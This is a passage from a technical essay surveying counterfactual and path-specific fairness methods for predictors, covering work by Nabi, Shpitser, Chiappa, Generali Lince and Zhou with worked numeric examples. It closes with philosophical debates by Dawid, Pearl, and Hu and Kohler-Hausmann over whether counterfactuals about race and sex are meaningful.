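Nabi and Shpitser fit a model to the data while forcing the forbidden effect to be close to zero. The fitted distribution represents a hypothetical fair world, but new applicants come from the real world, so their values for some variables may not be usable. The method averages over those variables instead.

| Data and forbidden paths | Effect before (odds ratio) | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
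|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: direct effect of race | 1.3 | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Adult: sex directly and through marital status | 3.16 | 82% | 72% |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and the constraint kept it between 0.95 and 1.05. In the COMPAS data, leaving out race gave an accuracy of 64.0%, so the constraint preserved more information. The Adult result is much worse. The constrained predictor could use only sex, age and nationality for new people. About 76% of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate than the constrained predictor.

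The constraint also depends on a good estimate of the effect. In a simulation with a direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong equation for the outcome. When estimated with that equation, the effect fell to between −0.5 and 0.5 after training. A more robust estimator gave 3.07, so the constraint had removed none of the effect.

#### When averages cancel

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the most accurate predictor under such a constraint. For squared error it is

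$$\psi^*(z) = \psi_0(z) - \Theta\,\frac{D(z)}{E[D^2]},$$

where ψ₀ is the best unconstrained predictor and Θ is its unfair effect. D(z) measures how much the effect would change if we altered the prediction for people with record z. The correction adds Θ²/E[D²] to the average squared error.

In the executive's company, half the staff are men and U₁ has variance 1. The unconstrained predictor, A + X, predicts one unit more for a man than for a woman with the same performance. The corrected predictions are as follows.

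| Performance | Woman's predicted salary | Man's predicted salary |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.73 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.80 |

The average direct effect is now exactly zero, but sex still affects most predictions. Men gain if they perform badly and lose if they perform well. This predictor adds 0.13 to the average squared error, compared with 0.20 for the best predictor that ignores sex and so has no direct effect on anyone. Constraining only the average adds less error because it allows unfairness in opposite directions to cancel.

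*Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that Plecko and Bareinboim consider individual-level measures more powerful for this reason. Their *Causal Fairness Analysis* divides the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this decomposition into a rule for predictors. Users decide which of the three effects a business necessity justifies, and the others must be zero. These effects are averages, so setting them to zero does not make a prediction fair for every individual.

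#### When the data do not determine a path-specific effect

Some path-specific effects are not identifiable even without hidden confounding. Suppose sex affects a qualification M, which affects both a later test L and the hiring decision. If the direct path from M to hiring is unfair but the path through L is fair, computing the effect requires the value of M under one sex for hiring and its value under the other for L. The effect therefore depends on how these two values, M(0) and M(1), are related for the same person, which the data don't determine. Nabi and Benkeser call M a "recanting witness" and state that the effect is identifiable exactly when there is no such witness.

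If an effect is not identifiable, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing variables, bounding the effect, or constraining a larger set of paths whose effect is identifiable. The larger set is a safe substitute only if the effects along its paths all have the same sign. They object to deleting arrows until the effect becomes identifiable, calling this "redefining success".

#### Corrections for individuals

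*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) applies the idea to individuals by correcting the variables that A affects along unfair paths. The strength of the assumptions this correction needs depends on which paths are unfair.

If only the direct path is unfair, the analyst can keep a person's actual features and change the protected attribute in the equation for the outcome. A man with a performance of −0.5 would have a predicted salary of −0.5 instead of 0.5. His performance does not change, so his rank among women does not matter.

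If the path through performance is also unfair, the analyst has to correct the person's performance too. The correction changes it from −0.5 to 0.5 in the original model but leaves it at −0.5 in the reversed model. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) states that such corrections require an explicit representation of the unobserved randomness. Chiappa infers latent variables and penalises their dependence on A, so this version has the same identification problem as other generative methods.

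### Redrawing the noise

Generali Lince and colleagues keep one latent variable, V, but change what a counterfactual holds fixed. In their main example, V is a student's ability. The student's record also depends on luck, such as whether a neighbour disrupted their homework.

The usual calculation infers both a student's ability and their luck, and keeps both when it changes the student's group. Generali Lince and colleagues keep only the ability and draw new luck at random, so for the purposes of fairness they treat all students with the same ability as the same person. They redraw the luck even if the group stays the same, so a student's counterfactual record in their own group can differ from their real one.

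Their criterion therefore amounts to demographic parity among people with the same V. If V is known, ordinary data are enough to check this, regardless of how a person's luck in one group relates to their luck in another.

The new meaning also permits some odd predictors. Suppose a score equals ability plus luck, and luck is equally likely to add or subtract 10 points in either group. A predictor could return the score in group 0 and twice the ability minus the score in group 1. Students with an ability of 60 would receive 50 or 70 with equal probability in both groups, so the predictor meets the criterion. But a lucky student with that ability would get 70 in group 0 and, with the same luck, 50 in group 1.

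#### The best predictor under this definition

The predictor that Generali Lince and colleagues derive behaves more sensibly. It ranks a student's ordinary prediction among those for students with the same ability and group, finds the predictions with that rank in every group, and averages them:

$$f_0(x,s) = \sum_{s'} w_{s'}\, F^{-1}_{v,s'}\big(F_{v,s}(f(x,s))\big).$$

Here f is the original predictor, w_{s′} is the share of people in group s′, and F_{v,s} is the distribution function of predictions in group s at ability v. Suppose the prediction at the 75th percentile is 72 in one group and 64 in the other. If the groups are equally large, students at that percentile in both groups receive the average, 68. The adjusted predictor is also fair when luck stays fixed, provided that a change of group would preserve a student's rank among people of equal ability.

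On the law school data, with ability estimated by the 2017 method, this predictor's error was 5.4% higher than an ordinary regression's, compared with 8.6% for a predictor based on ability alone. It therefore recovered some of the information that the ability estimate leaves out. Its unfairness was 0.9% of the regression's, compared with 0.15% for the ability-only predictor.

Users who want more accuracy can mix the fair and original predictors. In theory, an equal mixture has a quarter of the original unfairness and a quarter of the extra squared error that full fairness requires.

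The bound on unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as many records. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, in general, no estimator of the best fair predictor can converge faster.

Redrawing the noise removes the uncertainty about luck, but the method still requires V, the student's ability. In the synthetic experiment, V was one of the recorded features. If an analyst has to infer V, a model that reverses it in one group can fit the data just as well, and would match the most able students in one group with the least able in the other.

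### Combining actual and counterfactual predictions

Zhou and colleagues ask how accurate an exactly fair predictor can be. They assume that U is independent of A and that a person's record determines U. They prove that the best fair predictor is then a weighted average of the best unconstrained predictions for the person's actual and counterfactual records:

$$\phi_{\text{fair}}(x,a) = P(A=a)\,\phi(x,a) + P(A=a')\,\phi(x_{a'},a').$$

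In the example where A affects the outcome itself, Y = 3U + A. For a person with U = 0.5, the unconstrained prediction is 2.5 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 0. If the groups are the same size, the fair prediction is 2 in both worlds.

For squared error, the unavoidable loss of accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)\; E_U\Big[\big(E[Y\mid U,A=1]-E[Y\mid U,A=0]\big)^2\Big].$$

In the example, the increase in expected loss is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. For classification with cross-entropy loss, the increase is the mutual information between A and Y given U, or how much information a person's group adds about the outcome once U is known.

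Under these assumptions, the weighted average is the expected value of Y given U, which is the predictor that an analyst who knew U would get by regressing Y on U with enough data. The advantage of the new form is that an analyst can apply it to an existing model without retraining it, as long as some method supplies the counterfactual records.

#### The cost depends on the causal model

Zhou and colleagues call this loss the inherent trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but the observed data do not determine its size. The original and reversed red car models both satisfy the assumptions and fit the same records. In the original model, Y = 3U in both groups, so exact fairness does not reduce accuracy. In the reversed model, Y = 3(−1)^A U, and the difference between the groups at a given U is −6U. The loss is then 0.25 × 36 = 9, the full variance of accident rates, and the best fair predictor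 gives everyone the same price.

The reversed model also shows that guaranteeing fairness to individuals can reduce accuracy much more than guaranteeing it to groups. The formula 3X − 6A meets the group criterion with no loss of accuracy, whereas fairness to each driver would make the records useless.

#### Imperfect counterfactuals

Zhou and colleagues also calculate what happens if the counterfactual records are slightly wrong. Suppose no estimate is off by more than ε, and a change of one unit in x changes the prediction by at most L. A change of group then alters the combined prediction by at most Lε on average. For squared error, the additional loss of accuracy is at most

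$$\mathrm{Var}(A)\Big(L^2\varepsilon^2 + 2L\varepsilon\, E_U\big|E[Y\mid U,A=1]-E[Y\mid U,A=0]\big|\Big).$$

The insurer can reach both limits. Suppose it again estimates the effect of group on redness as 1.6 instead of 2, so that ε = 0.4, but averages predictions from 3X − 6A, which is already fair and has L = 3. The driver with A = 1 and redness 2.5 has an actual prediction of 1.5 and an estimated counterfactual prediction of 2.7, which average 2.1. With A = 0, the same driver would have received 0.9. Averaging therefore introduces a gap of 1.2, exactly Lε, and raises the average squared error from 0 to 0.36.

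These limits are useful for small errors but not for a wrong assumption about cross-world dependence. If the insurer assumes that drivers keep their rank when they would reverse it, the error for each driver is 2|U|, which has no upper limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

In simulations with correct counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues compared their averaging method with a predictor based on U and with Zuo and colleagues' symmetric features. All three were exactly fair, and averaging had the lowest error. A regression on U is equally good in theory, so averaging presumably did better than the U-based predictor because of how well the models fitted finite samples. When they added random errors to the counterfactuals and to U, every method became less fair and less accurate, but averaging remained the best at each level of noise.

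Some of the damage arose because the original predictor had not been trained on records like the estimated counterfactuals. Zhou and colleagues therefore added those records to its training data, labelling each with the real person's outcome. On simulated law students with sex as the protected attribute, this version was fairer and more accurate than the two alternatives. The true counterfactuals came from a generative model fitted to the real records, so the experiment tests estimation errors within that model.

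### Required knowledge, guarantees and costs

| Approach | What the analyst must know or assume | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-descendants only | Which variables A does not affect | Exact fairness to individuals, whatever the equations | All information in variables that A affects |
| Several candidate models | A list of complete causal models | Approximate fairness to most individuals, in the listed models only | Accuracy, especially if the models disagree strongly |
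| Total effect on groups | No unmeasured confounding of A | The same distribution of predictions whichever group everyone belongs to | Any promise to individuals |
| Average effects along paths | A causal diagram and independence across worlds | No average effect along forbidden paths | Protection against effects that cancel, and sometimes information in mediators |
| Individual corrections along paths | A causal diagram, plus equations for any mediators on forbidden paths | No effect on individuals along those paths, if the equations are right | Independence from latent variables, unless only the direct path is forbidden |
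| Redrawn noise | Each person's V | The same distribution of predictions among people with equal V | The requirement that a person's luck count the same way in every group |
| Averaged actual and counterfactual predictions | Each person's counterfactual record | Exact fairness at the lowest possible cost in accuracy | Protection if the counterfactuals are wrong |

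## Philosophical arguments about whether there is anything to recover

An estimate of a driver's aggressiveness or a student's knowledge can be wrong only if there is a true value. The proofs that data do not determine the latent variables leave open whether such a value exists. The records would look the same whether one causal model were true and nobody could tell which, or no causal model were true. Some statisticians doubt that people have definite outcomes in worlds that never happened, and some philosophers doubt that "the same person, but of another race" describes anyone.

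### Dawid's objection

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argues that nobody can observe a counterfactual or check the assumptions behind it, although the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In a reply, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) quotes Jeffreys's Law from Dawid's paper, the rule that models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inferences. The original and reversed red car models fit the same records, but the formula 3X − 6A is counterfactually fair under only one of them. An analyst who followed the rule would therefore draw no conclusion about whether the formula is counterfactually fair.

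Dawid objects to only some causal questions. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin needs to forecast the headache with and without it, and a trial can check both forecasts. Someone who asks whether aspirin cured yesterday's headache needs to know how the outcomes with and without aspirin on that one occasion are related. According to Pearl, Dawid accepts that question as valid but considers the answer untestable. Counterfactual fairness raises the same difficulty as the question about yesterday's headache, because it concerns a particular person whose group membership may already have affected their record.

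The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees with Dawid about such pairs of outcomes but notes that data can refute claims about the distribution of each outcome separately.

Dawid also doubts that pairs of potential outcomes exist. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) argue that such pairs make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that will happen. Even under that assumption, Dawid and Senn find it hard to account for conditions that arise after a treatment, or for the whims of whoever decides to give it.

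### Pearl's reply

Pearl accepts determinism as a working assumption and replies that only quantum phenomena might conflict with it. On this view, U is the sum of all the conditions, before and after the treatment, that could affect a person's response, including psychological and even spiritual ones. Every driver then has a true value of U, but it includes such things as which cars the dealer had in stock that day, so determinism gives no reason to call U aggressiveness.

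Pearl also argues that counterfactuals are testable. If a counterfactual matters to later decisions, the success of those decisions tests it, and if it does not matter, a mistake about it does no harm. Researchers could test the claim about aspirin by following people over many headaches and checking whether those it seemed to help once benefit more than average the next time, assuming that people's characteristics stay the same.

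The reply is much weaker for race, because nobody can assign a driver to one racial group for some years and then to the other. An insurer who relied on the wrong counterfactual could charge unfair prices, and nobody could detect the mistake from later accident records.

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) offers a further reply to Dawid. It argues that only a formal analysis of counterfactuals can separate the testable ones from the rest, and that no counterfactual question is metaphysical if one can justify assuming linearity. The linear equation X = 2A + U determines what colour our driver's car would have been. But the reversed model fits the records equally well, so the justification for linearity has to come from elsewhere.

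### If part of the outcome is pure chance

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) proposes a compromise. Pearl makes a probabilistic model deterministic by adding latent variables, but Beckers argues that even some simple cases contain no real properties for these variables to represent. Beckers still assigns probabilities to counterfactuals in such cases, provided that the model includes every real cause and leaves the rest to chance. A person's outcomes under different values of a cause are then independent once we hold the other causes fixed.

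This changes the answer for the driver in the version of the example with X = 2A + U + E, where E is everything besides aggressiveness that affects colour. If E is a lasting taste for red, it stays the same when the driver's group changes, and the car's redness would have been 0.5, as before. If E is pure chance at the moment of purchase, no fixed value carries over, and the counterfactual redness is normally distributed with mean 0.25 and variance 1.5.

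Car records are consistent with both accounts. Generali Lince and colleagues also draw new values for the noise, but they do so as a choice about what fairness should ignore, whereas Beckers does so on the grounds that there is no existing value to hold fixed. Aggressiveness could be a real trait on either account, so doubts about noise terms do not automatically extend to latent constructs.

Beckers's approach requires an analyst to know that no cause is missing. Beckers expects analysts to know this mainly about systems people have built, such as computer programs, and it would be very hard to establish for drivers or students.

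### What the proponents of counterfactual fairness concede

Kusner and colleagues cite Dawid when they admit that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable. Silva calls Dawid's paper "a most merciless critique" and shares his distaste for using counterfactuals in problems that do not need them. Silva acknowledges that the existence of counterfactuals is an untestable assumption, but notes that even Dawid accepts that they have some genuine uses.

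Silva recommends more work on partial identification, which gives a range of possible answers. The range accounts for uncertainty about which model is true. It is less useful to someone who doubts that any model is true, because the question may then have no answer. The bounds would still correctly describe which verdicts are consistent with the records.

Silva also concedes that interpreting a latent variable as, for example, a "grit index" is generally only for teaching, though it can help when the analyst has an explicit measurement model. Counterfactual fairness does not need grit or knowledge to be real, because a predictor can use the scores a person would have in each group instead of U, but it still assumes that each person has a definite score in the other group, which Dawid doubts.

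### The argument from social categories

Dawid's objection applies to aspirin as much as to race. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a problem specific to social categories, which would remain even if we could observe every outcome. The problem rests on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the two are separate events. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, because together they are the molecule.

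Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. A causal diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass. An analyst could delete those arrows and still calculate the other effects of being Catholic. They object that Catholicism without these beliefs and practices would be a different religion, so the calculation would no longer be about Catholics.

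They make the same claim about sex. Models of university admissions draw an arrow from sex to choice of department, but in their view the fact that maths is "a male-y thing" is part of what sex means in our society. Extended to latent variables, the argument runs as follows:

1. To calculate a counterfactual, a causal model changes A and leaves U and the other equations as they are.
2. This makes sense only if A is separate from the variables it affects, so that either could change while the other kept its meaning.
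3. Race and sex partly consist of the social patterns that causal models treat as their effects.
4. A is therefore not separate from those variables, and the model does not describe a coherent change of A.
5. U is supposed to be what stays the same about a person when A changes.
6. Without a coherent change of A, nothing fits that description, so U has no true value.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue for the first four steps. The separateness requirement has support within causal modelling, because Beckers's conditions for a realistic model rule out logical connections between the meanings of variables.

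#### Knowledge independent of race

The 2017 law school model holds a student's knowledge, K, fixed when it changes the student's race. Suppose that being Black in the United States partly consists of attending certain kinds of school and being treated in certain ways by teachers. A Black student who had been of another race would then have had a different education, and much of what a student knows comes from education. On this argument, there is no fact about what the student would have known independent of either education. K would still be a useful summary of grades and test scores, but it would not measure anything in the student.

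An analyst could redefine K as an ability to learn that exists before any schooling. Such an ability may be real, but grades and entrance scores reflect it only in combination with years of teaching. The analyst would also need a new argument that this ability is independent of race.

#### How strong the argument is

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an example about earlobes to defend the claim that sex partly consists of social patterns. An admissions officer who rejects applicants for having attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but does not commit the special wrong of discrimination, because earlobes have no wider social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, rejecting them would become discrimination. The example suggests that social patterns help explain why sex discrimination is wrong. But they could explain this equally well if they were effects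 of sex, so the example does not show that they are part of sex.

It is also questionable whether Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument about social categories applies to individuals. They accept that a particular Catholic can reject the Pope and skip Mass, but argue that Catholicism itself would change if accepting the Pope and attending Mass were no longer connected with it. Counterfactual fairness concerns one applicant in an otherwise unchanged society, where maths would still be "a male-y thing" if one female applicant had been male. They reply that individual cases matter only for what they reveal about general relations. That is reasonable in a study of admissions, but less so when the question is whether a university treated one applicant fairly.

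Finally, if race consists only partly of social patterns, some features of a person may lie outside it. A student's month of birth, for example, could stay the same if the student's race were different. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that what stays the same depends on what race is, which cannot be learned from the data. This is still a serious problem for K, because knowledge is closely tied to schooling.

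#### Three views of race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow the counterfactual. They consider three:

- **Biological essentialism** treats race as a set of inherited traits, which a model could vary like any other trait. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this theory as scientifically outdated and potentially harmful.
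- **Racial scepticism** denies that races exist, which leaves nothing to vary.
- **Social constructivism** holds that history and power created racial categories, and that the concept is worth keeping in order to fight injustice.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with the biological theory. Their case against combining counterfactual fairness with constructivism is the weakest part of the argument. They say that race, as constructivists understand it, arguably cannot vary apart from the fight against injustice, but counterfactual fairness is meant to be part of that fight. A constructivist could say that a person might have occupied a different position in a racial hierarchy, though it would remain unclear what else about the person would have been the same.

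### Replies about race and sex as causes

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for several more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could do them all together. This makes it reasonable to say that race affects test scores, for example through biased marking or worse schools.

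Counterfactual fairness has a definite latent variable to recover only after someone has listed the specific interventions that count as changing race. Suppose two Black students both score 152. Biased marking lowered each score by 2 points, and an underfunded school lowered the first student's score by another 5. If changing race means changing only the marking, both would have scored 154. If it also means changing the school, the first would have scored 159 and the second 154. Each list of interventions gives a definite answer, but the students are equal only under the first.

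*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* does not apply its test of ignorability to race, partly because race can be seen in a similar way, as a "bundle of sticks", and it is then unclear how to interpret a counterfactual. Even with an agreed list, Dawid's objection would apply to each student's pair of scores.

Kusner and colleagues also point to experiments that vary perceived race. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard...* (Jessica, 2023) discusses the best-known example, a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan used fictitious job applications to test whether employers responded differently to the same résumés under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal.

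Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply on the grounds that people disagree about what race is, so it is unclear what an employer perceives. Their objection seems too strong, because if changing the name changes an employer's response, the name is a cause of that response, whatever the correct theory of race. How much racial discrimination the experiment captures is a separate question.

But the experiment does not support a latent variable for the applicant, because it holds a piece of paper fixed and nobody has to infer anything about a person. An auditor can test an algorithm the same way, by submitting one file under two names and comparing the outputs. The insurer's race-blind formula, 1.5X, would pass this test, although it charges our driver 3 more for belonging to the group. To find that penalty, the auditor must know what car the driver would have had if they did not belong to the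 group, which requires the latent variable.

Silva replies that race has many aspects, and although it is not obvious that a single intervention could control all of them, it does not follow that no aspect of race is a cause. Silva calls the contrary argument an "old favorite zombie". Silva also quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who observes that many statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that either affects SAT scores. This observation about motives does not rebut their argument.

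Silva's logical point is correct, and it justifies studying the effect of biased marking or of a name. It only partly answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because they question whether sex is separate from its supposed effects, not just whether one intervention could control everything. It also does not identify what about a person would stay the same if every aspect of race changed at once. All three replies therefore defend talk of causes, but only the one about specific interventions offers a route to a person-level latent variable. That route requires an agreed list and definite outcomes for each person.

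### Questions that data alone cannot settle

A more practical objection does not depend on any theory of what exists. Jessica reports a talk in which the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued that causal methods fall short of their promise. They are elegant, but they require assumptions that researchers cannot justify from the observational data they usually have, and they often leave a hard social science question unresolved.

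The post quotes an example from Lily Hu. Jamal is a Black student at Pomona High School with a grade average of 3.7. To judge whether an employer treated him fairly, we need his white counterpart, Greg. Hu describes three candidates:

| Greg | What the comparison adjusts for | Grade average | Average of Jamal's and Greg's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same school, same grades | Nothing except race | 3.7 | 3.70 |
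| Same school, higher grades | The racial gap in grades at that school | 3.9 | 3.80 |
| A nearby, mainly white school | The school and the national racial gap in grades | 3.82 | 3.76 |

The last column shows the grade a predictor would use if it averaged actual and counterfactual grades. More records would improve the estimates of the two gaps in grades but would not show which Greg is the right one. That depends on how race affects schooling and on which of those effects an employer may fairly consider.

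Kusner and colleagues could accept much of this, because they ask analysts to build models from knowledge of the subject, and Silva says value judgements are a necessary input. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to draw diagrams of what constitutes a social category before they debate what is fair. Such a diagram might help explain why the three Gregs differ, but it would not provide Jamal's latent variable or a rule for predicting his performance.
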